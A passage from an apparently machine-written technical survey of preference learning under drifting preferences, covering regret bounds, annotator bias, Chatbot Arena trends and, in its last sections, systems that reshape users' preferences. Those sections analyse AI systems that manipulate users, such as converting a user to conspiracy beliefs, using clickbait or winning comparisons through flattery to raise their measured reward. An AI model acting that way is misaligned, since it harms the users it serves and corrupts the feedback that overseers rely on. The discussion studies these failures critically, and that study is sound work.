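error ≈ √(dv)

With noisy rewards, the error from limited data shrinks only as 1/√m, so the lowest achievable error is much higher. For v of one millionth and d = 10, the error here is about 0.003, compared with 0.022 for noisy rewards with ten arms. The first number is a share of wrong predictions and the second is a loss in reward, but they do grow at different rates as v increases. Hanneke and colleagues also cite a proof by Helmbold and Long (1994) that for linear rules, even a learner that sees every label can't always keep its error below about √(dv)/7.

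For linear rules and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can reach this floor by requesting labels in a fraction √(dv) of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this is about one round in 300. Their algorithm works in batches of about √(d/v) rounds, or about 3,200 here. In each batch, it finds a rough boundary between the two labels, then asks only about inputs in an increasingly narrow band around that boundary. Meanwhile, it predicts with the rule from the previous batch.

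The logarithmic factor in the label bound is about 39 here, which would raise the rate to about 12% of rounds. The constants in the proof are also so large that the guarantee is vacuous unless v is below about 10⁻¹¹.

If a larger error ε is acceptable, a batch can last about ε/v rounds and still needs only about d well-chosen labels. This suggests a label rate of dv/ε, compared with Kv/ε³ for noisy answers. For ε = 0.05 and d = K = 10, the rates are 200 and 80,000 labels per million rounds. Their ratio is 1/ε² = 400, roughly the number of noisy answers needed to measure a preference to within ε. Most of the feedback in the running example therefore goes toward averaging out noise, and more reliable judgments could greatly reduce the amount needed.

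For classes other than linear rules, a second algorithm asks only when its remaining candidate rules disagree, much like AURORA. But it brings back all discarded rules at the start of each batch. Its label rate is about √(dv) multiplied by the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules become more alike. If rules that each differ from the true one on 1% of inputs can together disagree on 5% of inputs, the coefficient is at least 5. When the coefficient is very large, the learner may have to ask in almost every round.

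Restarting on schedule also helps with abrupt changes. For linear rules, each abrupt change adds about √(d/v) mistakes, or 3,200 in the example, but the bound on the number of labels stays the same because the learner already relearns the rule at each restart.

Both of these algorithms require the value of v. Hanneke and colleagues give a third that doesn't, and it also handles drift that speeds up and slows down. It learns from the longest recent stretch of rounds that a single rule fits with roughly d mistakes. But it uses the label from every round, so it doesn't save any feedback.

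### How fast do people's preferences change?

All of these feedback rates depend on v, which seems never to have been measured directly for human preferences between AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that didn't change during that time.

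For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of the increase. The increase remained after they controlled for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts. People seem to have become harder to satisfy as better models appeared.

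Their choices between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so a steady change of more than about 0.25 points a month is unlikely. If the total drift were 0.25 points a month, the formula would require only about 200 queries a month for ten arms and ε = 0.05.

But v could be higher than this, because the trend is an average over many pairs of models. Opposite changes in different pairs can cancel out in the average while still adding to V_T. People could also come to prefer shorter answers without changing which model wins overall. An assistant that chooses between styles would need to follow that change, which the average wouldn't show.

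The difference between the two trends is still a good reason to use comparisons. If a system used "acceptable or not" verdicts as rewards, a general rise in standards would count toward V_T. At the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month, the formula would require about 1,500 queries a month for ε = 0.05, even though the best option might never change. A system that needs absolute verdicts can correct them with fixed reference items. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

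Individuals also give different answers to the same question within days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. About 10 to 18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual choice in controversial cases, compared with only about 1% in uncontroversial ones.

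This variation could be noise rather than drift. A person with a fixed 86% chance of choosing patient A would choose the other patient 14% of the time, however long the study lasted. Boerstler and colleagues also found that answers varied more when a person gave the two patients similar priority, which is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for fixed preferences. They found significant differences between models fitted to separate sessions, and they suggest that people may change how they decide. But each session had only 60 questions, so the fitted models would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed. The analysis covers just 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

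Researchers could measure v by asking the same people the same comparisons at many intervals. Lasting drift would make disagreement between answers grow with the interval, whereas noise alone would produce as much disagreement after a day as after a year. Small changes would take a lot of data to detect. For a preference near 60%, estimating a change of one percentage point between two dates with a standard error of half a point takes about 19,000 comparisons of the same pair on each date.

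## When tasks and preferences change together

The feedback rate Kv/ε³ applies to a single set of drifting preferences, while the transfer bounds for new tasks assume that preferences within a task stay fixed. A deployed assistant faces new tasks and drifting preferences at once. If its recipe answers begin to lose comparisons, the number of new comparisons it needs depends on what else has changed.

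In the linear model with shared features, we can split each task's weights into a common part and a part of its own:

θ_n = B (c + w_n)

As before, B combines 100 measurements of a response into five qualities. The five numbers in c give the importance of each quality across all tasks, and w_n gives the amounts by which task n differs from c. Four kinds of change are possible.

1. A new task arrives, such as reviewing contracts. Only its w_n is unknown.
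2. Preferences shift in one task. For example, users want warmer recipes but feel the same as before about contracts. One w_n changes.
3. Preferences shift in every task at once, because users have grown tired of long explanations whatever the subject. The common part c changes.
4. The features themselves change. Users may begin to care about a quality that B leaves out, such as humour, or length may stop being a sign of thoroughness. B changes.

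### Costs paid once and costs paid per task

These cases differ in how many comparisons they require. With p unknown numbers and n comparisons, the mean squared error in predicted reward differences is roughly 4p/n if the rewards are close together. Reducing the typical error to 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points in a preference probability, therefore takes about 400 comparisons per unknown number.

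| Change | Unknown numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One new task | 5 | 2,000 |
| Shift in one task | up to 5 | up to 2,000 |
| Common shift in 100 tasks, learned from all of them together | up to 5 | up to 2,000 |
| Common shift in 100 tasks, learned separately in each | up to 500 | up to 200,000 |
| New features, but the same weights on the five qualities | about 500 | 200,000 |
| New features and new weights in 100 tasks | about 1,000 | 400,000 |

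No theorem guarantees these figures. They are based on the assumptions that the assistant knows what has changed and when, that the tasks are diverse enough to reveal all five qualities, and that old comparisons remain fully valid for everything that hasn't changed. Having to detect changes would increase the figure in every row.

The assistant needs to learn the features only once, for as long as they last, but it must learn new weights for every new task and every shift within a task. A shift common to all tasks takes only 20 comparisons per task if the assistant recognizes it as common, and 100 times as many if it doesn't. If the assistant instead mistakes a shift in recipes alone for a common one, it will change its answers in 99 other tasks where the old ones were right.

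Without shared features, each task has 100 unknown weights and takes 40,000 comparisons to learn. Learning the features first takes fewer comparisons in total only if at least six tasks use them before the features change.

### When the shared features change

Qin, Menara and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Stationary Representation Learning in Sequential Linear Bandits*, prove a regret bound for the fourth case with numerical rewards. Their tasks arrive in E consecutive groups, called environments, and each environment has its own m shared features. The learner isn't told when a new environment begins. Up to logarithms, and under conditions explained below, its regret over N tasks of τ rounds is

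regret ≈ dm√(ENτ) + Nm√τ

Only the first term, the cost of learning features, grows with the number of environments. This matches the division in the count of comparisons.

In the earlier example with 5,000 tasks, regret per task rises from about 12,000 with fixed features to 27,000 if the features change every 500 tasks. If they change every 25 tasks, it is 105,000, slightly more than the 100,000 for learning each task separately. In general, the features have to last for more than about m² tasks for shared learning to do better than learning each task separately. An algorithm that matched the known lower bound would need them to last for only about six tasks, as in the count above.

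To detect a new environment, the algorithm starts each task with some probing actions orthogonal to all the features it has learned. If the task still fits those features, the rewards from these actions are only noise, so when the rewards clearly differ from noise, the algorithm discards the features and explores all d directions again for several tasks.

For weights of length 1, the printed formula requires about 27,000 of these probing rounds per task in this example, even when the new features are at right angles to the old ones. That would roughly double the regret of 27,000 for features that change every 500 tasks. The required number also grows as 1/κ², where κ is the sine of the smallest angle between the old and new feature spaces. If the two spaces share even one direction, κ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover users who keep caring about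 four of the five qualities and replace the fifth, which seems a more likely change than replacing all five. It also assumes diverse tasks within every environment.

### Keeping the weights that stay fixed

A learner that discards everything after a partial change relearns much that it already knew. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, split the weights of a linear bandit into a fixed part and a part that moves:

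θ_t = β + δ_t

The two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces. If δ_t lies in an s-dimensional subspace, the learner should only need to relearn s numbers after each change instead of d. The algorithm has two phases.

1. It divides a long record of past rounds into windows and looks for groups of features that are uncorrelated with each other in every window. It then checks which groups have had the same relation to the reward throughout.
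2. It estimates β from the whole record. As new rewards arrive, it subtracts the part that β explains and learns δ_t from what is left.

With a long enough record, regret over the next T rounds is of order s√T instead of d√T. For d = 100, s = 5 and T = 10,000, that is 500 instead of 10,000, and 10,000 is the maximum possible if regret per round is at most 1. Although the title refers to dynamic regret, the proof holds the weights constant during these T rounds, so the bound applies to one stretch between changes.

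The record may have to be extremely long. Even if the learner is told which directions are fixed, the bound contains an extra term for errors in β. For features of length at most 1, this term becomes as small as the main one only when the record is about 1,600 times as long as the new stretch, ignoring constants, or about 16 million rounds in the example. In simulations by Lazzaretto and colleagues, however, a record of 1,000 rounds was enough to beat a standard algorithm over the next 500 when three of ten dimensions changed.

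Treating a moving weight as fixed is a more serious mistake than treating a fixed weight as moving, which only wastes some feedback. When the learner treats a moving weight as fixed, it relies on a historical average, and the resulting loss depends on how far the weight's present value is from that average. A preference that has never moved in the record could still move later. The learner can add new rounds to the record and estimate β again, but millions of old observations would outweigh them for a long time.

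### When only some users change

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, apply selective forgetting to a system with many users. A small neural network chooses among responses from language models, and users rate the chosen response. The network is pretrained on comparisons but receives only ratings once it is in use. In each round, PEARL does the following:

1. It predicts the user's rating of each response and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for users whose recent ratings it predicted badly.
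2. It shows the response with the highest total and sees the rating.
3. It reduces its uncertainty about responses with similar features.
4. If the prediction was worse than usual for this user, it adds uncertainty back along the same features, in proportion to the squared error.

The abstract claims that regret scales with the number of users whose preferences have shifted, not with the total number of users. The proposition behind this claim is weaker. It bounds regret by the sum of three terms:

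- 2e_u T_u for each stable user, where T_u is the number of interactions with user u and e_u is the error at which predictions for that user settle
- about √(d T_u) for each user who has shifted, up to logarithms
- a smaller cost for detecting the shifts

The first term grows in proportion to the number of interactions with stable users, so it is small only if the network already predicts their ratings well. If e_u is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound allows a regret of 0.1 per interaction, or 100,000 over a million interactions, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Noise in the ratings keeps the measured error above zero even when the predictions are perfect.

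Even a measured error of zero doesn't guarantee low regret. An earlier step of the proof uses the largest prediction error over all responses, but the system measures its error only on the response it shows. Suppose it correctly predicts that a user will rate the terse style 0.7, but predicts 0.5 for the step-by-step style, which the user would rate 0.9. It keeps showing the terse style, so it measures no error but incurs a regret of 0.2 each time.

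The claim that PEARL detects a shift after one interaction has the same limitation. The claim holds if the user starts to dislike what the system shows. If the user instead comes to like something the system doesn't show, there is no error to detect.

The term for shifted users is also too large to be informative in the accompanying experiments. With d = 128 and 33 interactions per user, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate a regret of about 215 per shifted user, but the loss cannot exceed 33 because ratings are at most 1. The term would fall below this limit of 1 per interaction only after about 1,400 interactions per user.

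They also prove that if preferences shift in s of d directions, a learner that adds uncertainty only in those directions needs to add d/s times less than one that discounts everything equally. For d = 128 and s = 5, that is about 25 times less. The proof assumes that the learner's uncertainty is about equal in every direction and that it adds uncertainty exactly where preferences shifted. PEARL isn't given those directions, so it adds uncertainty along all the features of a response whose rating it predicted poorly. If a long and accurate answer gets an unexpectedly low rating because it is long, PEARL adds uncertainty about accuracy as well as length.

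The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proposition is. They use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. When the experimenters inverted the ratings of half the users, PEARL's choices had an average rating of 0.641. The same kind of network without an exploration bonus scored 0.601, a version that never added uncertainty back scored 0.616, and random choice scored 0.542. Without inversion, PEARL scored 0.681 and the network without a bonus scored 0.684. But inverting a user's ratings makes their favourite responses their least favourite, which is the easiest kind of shift to notice.

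### Users who change into a known type

A user whose preferences change may come to resemble a group of users the system already knows. The system then only has to identify that group, which can take far less feedback than learning the user's new preferences from scratch.

Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, study a recommendation system in which each user belongs to one of a limited number of types and may switch between them. The system recommends each item to a user at most once, so it must rely on the likes and dislikes of similar users. S changes per user add a loss of order √(ST), the same growth as the shift rate. The system must be given an upper limit on the number of changes in advance.

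Pooling feedback creates a problem that a single-user system doesn't have. If a user changes type and the system doesn't detect the change, it keeps using that person's answers to make recommendations to everyone in the old group. The algorithm therefore retests users at random times and removes those who no longer match their group, until the next scheduled restart.

The theorem requires far too many ratings to be practical. For 1,500 users who each like any given item either 75% or 25% of the time, with a moderate difference between types (a gap of 0.5 in the paper's measure of similarity), the formula requires every user to rate about 37,000 items before the system sorts users into groups. In a simulation based on film ratings from 247 users, Huleihel and colleagues used only ten items. Over 600 rounds, with preferences that changed every 100 rounds, likes exceeded dislikes by 326 per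 user with restarts every 100 rounds and by 137 without restarts. The simulation left out the test for detecting users who had changed, so it supports only the restarts.

In *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits*, Li, Wu and Wang (2020) use the same statistical test to detect changes and to match users. The test checks whether one linear model fits two sets of observations about as well as two separate models do.

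1. If too many of a user's recent rewards don't fit that user's model, the algorithm stores the model and starts a new one.
2. It compares the new model with every other model, including stored ones and those of other users.
3. It pools the observations from all the models that match and uses them to choose the next arm.

When a user's preferences change, the system can immediately use what it learned about other users, or about the same user months earlier. But a new model with few observations can seem to match almost any group, so the first choices after a change may rely on the wrong groups. The proof also assumes that changes are abrupt and large enough to detect, and that groups are clearly separate, but slow drift violates both assumptions. In simulations with numerical rewards, the algorithm had lower regret than the competing methods when users formed groups, when their preferences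 shifted, and when both happened.

### Tasks that come back

The same idea applies to tasks. Suppose recipes and contracts alternate in blocks of 10,000 rounds, so that each gets 50 blocks in a million rounds. Preferences among ten styles differ between the two tasks but stay fixed within each, and the request identifies the task. One learner starts over in each block, while another stores what it learned about each task.

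| | Learner that restarts | Learner that stores |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, from the rate √(Kτ) | 100 × 316 = 31,600 | 2 × 2,236 ≈ 4,500 |
| Comparisons for an average regret of 0.05 | 100 × 4,000 = 400,000 | 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 |

Now suppose there is only one switch, from recipes to contracts, halfway through the run. Both learners then have a regret of about 4,500 and need 8,000 comparisons. The learner that restarts loses what it learned about recipes, but this adds nothing to its dynamic regret, which penalizes forgetting only if the old task comes back.

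If the request doesn't reveal the task, the learner also has to recognize it. The regret bound of Li and colleagues depends mainly on the number of distinct sets of preferences, here two, instead of the number of blocks, but it adds a term for identifying the task in every block. With 25 features, a restarting learner has a regret of about 250,000 in the alternating example. Reusing old models reduces the main term to about 35,000. If the rewards have a noise level of 0.5, identifying the task adds about 1,200 per block even under favourable assumptions, and this accounts for most of the resulting total of about 157,000.

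Research on continual learning for language models usually treats forgetting as a failure in itself. *COPR* (2024) trains a model on a sequence of preference datasets and is designed to keep it close to the best policy for every past task. It saves part of each old dataset and strengthens the penalty for a task when the model moves too far from that task's best policy. This protects old skills whether or not anyone will need them again. That is sensible if old tasks might return or if the old data taught the model to avoid harmful answers.

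The method works as intended for new tasks, but when preferences shift, the model needs to forget the old ones, and the objective preserves them instead. Suppose the best policy for the old data uses the terse style 90% of the time, and the best policy for new data on the same prompts uses it 10% of the time. If both datasets count equally, the objective is smallest at 50%, which suits neither the old preferences nor the new ones.

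Stored preferences can also go out of date while the learner works on another task. If preferences for recipes and contracts each drift by a total of 1 over the million rounds, a learner that stores preferences must relearn each task about 20 times, as in the earlier restart calculation. This takes 160,000 comparisons, up from 8,000 without drift but still fewer than the 400,000 needed to restart in every block.

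With N tasks that drift independently, the same calculation gives a feedback rate of

B/T ≈ NKv / ε³

For 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, this is eight comparisons per round, but each round allows only one. If requests are spread evenly across the tasks, the average regret can't fall below about (NKv)^(1/3) = 0.1, compared with 0.022 for one task. But if only the part common to every task drifts, and the learner already knows how the tasks differ, it can pool its comparisons and needs feedback in only 8% of rounds.

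This formula extends the restart calculation for one task and is not a proven bound. None of the six works discussed here combines new tasks, drift, comparisons and a limit on queries. *COPR* learns new tasks from people's rankings of responses but sets no limit on queries. The other five learn from rewards or ratings while in use.

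## Unreliable feedback, and systems that change what people want

The bounds so far assume that each comparison is a noisy reading of the preferences the assistant should follow, and that those preferences change for reasons unrelated to what the assistant does. Both assumptions are doubtful for a system that learns from paid annotators and talks with millions of people.

### Several imperfect judges

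Noise averages out, but a shared bias doesn't. If annotators pick longer answers because they look more thorough, asking more annotators gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much regret this can cause. In each of T rounds, their learner produces an output, and M sources compare it with the output of a fixed reference system. A source can be an annotator, a reward model or an automated test. An imagined ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p*, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. Every source has the same limit on its total deviation:

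sum over rounds of |p_m − p*| ≤ ω

If the ideal judge would pick an output 60% of the time and an annotator picks it 61% of the time, that round adds 0.01 to the annotator's total. Regret is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's output to the reference. Ignoring logarithms and the number of features, Shi and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ √(T/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of the two terms. Adding sources therefore helps only until the noise term, √(T/M), falls to about ω. Over a million rounds, the noise term is 1,000 with one source and 100 with a hundred sources.

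With real annotators, this limit may come very early. A constant bias of one percentage point gives ω = 10,000 over a million rounds, ten times the noise term for a single source. Because this ω grows in proportion to T, the worst-case average regret stays near 0.01 per round however long the run is. Unlike the similar floor under steady drift, this one doesn't fall when the feedback rate rises.

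The proof of the ω term uses two options. The ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference 51% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source prefers each option to the reference 50% of the time. Each source deviates by at most 0.01 per round, and its answers give no information about which option is better. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least 5,000 in one of the two possible cases. This worst case assumes that all the sources are wrong in the same way. Biases that differ between annotators would partly cancel out, so a varied panel could do better.

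A learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. For ω = 100 and a hundred sources, that is 100,000 instead of about 200. Because its margin of error allows only for noise, the learner can rule out the true preferences and act on that mistake for a long time. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the remaining plausible reward functions disagree most, because biased answers do the most damage there. It doesn't try to identify unreliable sources.

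The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω, and its guarantee fails if the true total is higher. The bound above also assumes that the learner can predict the consequences of its actions. This is reasonable for a single answer but not for a conversation, because the user's replies are uncertain. Learning to predict them adds a term of order √T that doesn't shrink with M, because having more people judge the same conversation doesn't give the learner more conversations to learn from.

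Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead limit the bias in each comparison to ρ. For a language model that trains on comparisons of its own outputs, they prove that the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to ρ. The penalty grows as the model favours some responses over others more strongly than the reference model does, so the less the judges are trusted, the closer the model stays to the reference. They also prove that training approaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, but they don't bound regret. Limiting the bias in each comparison also doesn't avoid the floor, because a ρ of 0.01 allows a total deviation of 10,000 over a million comparisons.

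### New annotators or new preferences

Shi and colleagues measure regret against a single ideal judge and leave genuine disagreement between people to future work. But when people disagree, a change in who answers can look exactly like a change in people's preferences.

Suppose generalists make 80% of the comparisons and prefer the terse style to the step-by-step style 70% of the time. Specialists make the other 20% and prefer the terse style 40% of the time. The terse style wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of comparisons. Halfway through the run, the company hires a new contractor and the proportions reverse. The terse style now wins 46% of comparisons, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

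If the learner sees only which output won, the data are like tosses of a coin whose chance of heads drops from 64% to 46%. A real shift in everyone's preferences would produce the same data as a change in the mix of annotators, so no algorithm can distinguish them, however many comparisons it collects. An algorithm that detects shifts would discard its old estimates and switch to the step-by-step style. If the users still resemble the original mix of annotators, showing them the wrong style for half a million interactions adds 70,000 to the regret.

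The switch would be right if the annotators were the assistant's users, because most users would now prefer the step-by-step style. So whether the preferences have changed depends on whose preferences the assistant is supposed to follow.

The missing information is who made each comparison. With 200 comparisons from each group before and after the change, the company could estimate the change within each group with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish no change from a drop of 18 points. Following the same individuals is safer, since a group's membership can change too. The Chatbot Arena study did this when it checked whether returning voters had also become harder to satisfy. This method requires some annotators to stay on through the change, so replacing them gradually is better than replacing them all at once.

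If the company gives all its annotators a new labelling guide, they may start to reward thoroughness on the same day, even though users' preferences haven't changed. The company can't detect this just by tracking who answered, because the annotators are the same people as before. It could instead give the old guide to a random half of them, or collect some comparisons directly from users.

Even a real change in one person's answers may not be one that a system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that reflect better-formed preferences, from changes that a designer may want to ignore. It recommends giving recent answers more weight when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when the inconsistency is random. Choosing between these methods requires knowing why the answers changed, which may not be clear from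 the answers alone.

### Policy regret

Dynamic regret, which compares each round's choice with the best option in that round, takes the current preferences as given. An assistant that helped produce those preferences can therefore have zero dynamic regret even if it made things worse.

Suppose a student rates an assistant's responses from 0 to 1, and the assistant can give either hints or full answers. In the first round, both would get 0.5. The assistant's first choice then determines all later ratings:

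| First response | Later rating of hints | Later rating of full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hint | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An assistant that always gives full answers has zero dynamic regret, because the first round is a tie and the student prefers full answers in every later round. If the assistant had always given hints, the student would have rated them 0.9. Over a million rounds, the difference in total ratings is about 400,000.

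Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to include this difference:

policy regret = (total reward of the best fixed policy, if the learner had followed it from the start) − (the learner's total reward)

They point out that ordinary regret can favour sabotage, because a learner can keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes every alternative equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

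Comparisons are especially uninformative here. After getting used to full answers, the student prefers them to hints, so occasional checks would only confirm the assistant's choice. Numerical ratings would show that the student is only moderately satisfied, but not that 0.9 had been possible.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the effects of a choice can last forever. With ten options, at least one has a 10% or higher chance of being the learner's first choice. The environment can impose the maximum loss in every later round if the learner chooses that option first, and no loss otherwise. As with the catastrophic errors discussed earlier, the learner cannot recover from that choice. Over a million rounds, the expected policy regret is then about 100,000, although the ordinary regret is zero.

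Learning is possible if only the last m choices affect the environment. The learner can then keep each choice for a batch of τ rounds and give the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were one round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices. For K options, the policy regret is at most about

√(KTτ) + Tm/τ + τ

The best batch length grows as T^(1/3), and the regret grows as T^(2/3). In the running example with m = 1, the best batch is about 74 rounds long and the regret is about 41,000. If people react to the last 100 interactions, the best batch is about 1,600 rounds long and the regret is about 190,000. Even a fairly short memory therefore raises the regret far above the 3,160 for fixed preferences.

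This method needs the average loss of each batch, which comparisons between two outputs in the same batch can't provide. A system could collect absolute ratings instead, but people's rating standards can drift, as the votes on Chatbot Arena showed.

### Preferences that follow recommendations

The student example simply assumes how the student will react. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule for how preferences respond to recommendations. A vector p of length 1 describes a user's tastes, and a vector q of length 1 describes each item. The user's affinity for an item is p · q, which ranges from −1 to 1. After the user sees an item, the tastes change to

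p + η (p · q) q

and the result is then rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how easily the user changes. Tastes move toward an item that the user likes and away from one that the user dislikes.

If the system measures success by the user's current affinity, learning is almost trivial, because the system can show the same item forever, provided the user likes it at least slightly at the start. For example, if the initial affinity is 0.5 and η is 0.1, affinity rises to about 0.97 after 20 rounds, and total regret relative to perfect affinity never exceeds about 17. The system changes the user's tastes to match the item while learning almost nothing about them.

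Dean and Morgenstern therefore also score the system by how close the user's tastes stay to the original ones. By this score, the same system has a regret of about 500,000 over a million rounds, because the user's tastes end up 60 degrees from where they started. Policy regret would not reveal the problem if it still used current affinity as the reward. It would also be at most about 17, because no policy can do better than perfect affinity in every round.

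The system can keep tastes near their starting point by showing a random mixture of items whose effects on those tastes cancel out on average. Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret relative to the original tastes then grows only as log T. The proof requires a sufficiently rich set of items and a user who becomes less easily influenced over time. The constants are also very large. If the theorem's one unspecified constant is at its stated limit of 175, the bound for a million rounds is at least three billion, far more than the system could lose.

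The system must also learn the user's original tastes, but every item it shows to do so changes the user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings without noise can in principle identify the original tastes, at least locally, if the items cover every direction. They leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work. Their model also omits boredom, which would push tastes away from repeated items, and assumes that tastes never change on their own. It shows that a system can lower its regret by influencing tastes, but it isn't evidence of how strongly real recommendations change people.

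### Whose preferences count

The two scores for the same behaviour differ by a factor of almost 30,000, so the choice of preferences used to define regret matters a great deal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual formalism leaves this choice open. Their argument, applied to regret, has five premises.

1. People come to judge the same outcome differently. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food anyway.
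2. The assistant can influence which judgment she arrives at, for example by soothing her worries about her health.
3. In some cases, no policy is best according to every judgment that the person could arrive at. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.
4. Scoring a policy in these cases requires a decision about which judgments count. Dynamic regret includes such a decision, because its formula uses the preferences of the current round.
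5. Knowing how people would judge each outcome, and how the system would change those judgments, doesn't determine which judgments should count.

It follows that a regret bound can't justify the choice of preferences, since the definition of regret already depends on that choice.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the argument with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one has a reward of +100. A system that maximizes the total reward, scoring each round by his preferences at the time, will convert him if it has at least three rounds. By his original preferences, it should never show him such content, but by his later ones it always should.

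The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count because his later ones rest on false beliefs. This reason depends on the content, which the rewards don't describe. The same rewards could represent good teaching if the content were music lessons that a child dislikes at first and later values. So the objection gives a reason to prefer one answer for Bob, but it also supports the claim that the preferences alone don't provide that answer.

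Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences used to score a round | Reason for the choice | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person's current ones | They belong to the person who experiences the result | Making people easier to please pays off |
| Those at the end | People may judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
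| Those at the start | Changing them seems to bring no reward | Early views become locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | People can still change naturally | The system can't help people improve on that natural course |
| Current ones, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | This rules out influence | Almost any useful action may be forbidden |
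| Current ones, looking only one round ahead | The system can't plan to profit from later changes | Clickbait still pays, and the system loses the ability to plan |
| One set chosen as correct | Some preferences may be better informed | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| All that the person could come to have | The system must do at least as well as inaction by each of them | Inaction may be the only option left |

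A system that follows people's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard training on human feedback to the second row, because people judge a response after it has already affected them. A response can then win comparisons through flattery or a confident tone. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, this would also count as deviation from an ideal judge, so a system that influences its judges can make its own feedback less reliable.

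Running for longer can give a system more incentive to influence people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a system that maximizes current satisfaction and can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the period is long enough. Short planning periods aren't safe either. A system that looks only one round ahead will use clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it because clickbait erodes the user's trust.

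These small, constructed examples prove that each answer can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that it makes sense to ask how preferences would have developed without the system, which is hard to establish for something people use every day. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences should count.

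More recent work mostly adds restrictions on influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects to relying on later preferences, because satisfying a preference a system has induced is different from the flourishing that comes with informed, considered and revisable commitments. It also objects to relying on the original preferences, because a system can follow a person's stated goal while reducing their ability to revise it. This view is closest to choosing one set of preferences as correct, and it still requires someone to judge which commitments are informed and considered.

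*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may change people's preferences, both in total and in a single step. It measures the change against a baseline that depends on the setting, such as the change a human tutor would have caused in education. These limits reduce the harm from using the wrong benchmark, but they don't determine which preferences to use when scoring a system that stays within them.

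Applying the limits would also take a lot of feedback. One way to estimate the baseline is to follow similar people who don't use the assistant. Measuring a small difference between them and the assistant's users takes as many comparisons as measuring the same amount of drift between two dates. Such people would also become harder to find as more people used AI assistants.
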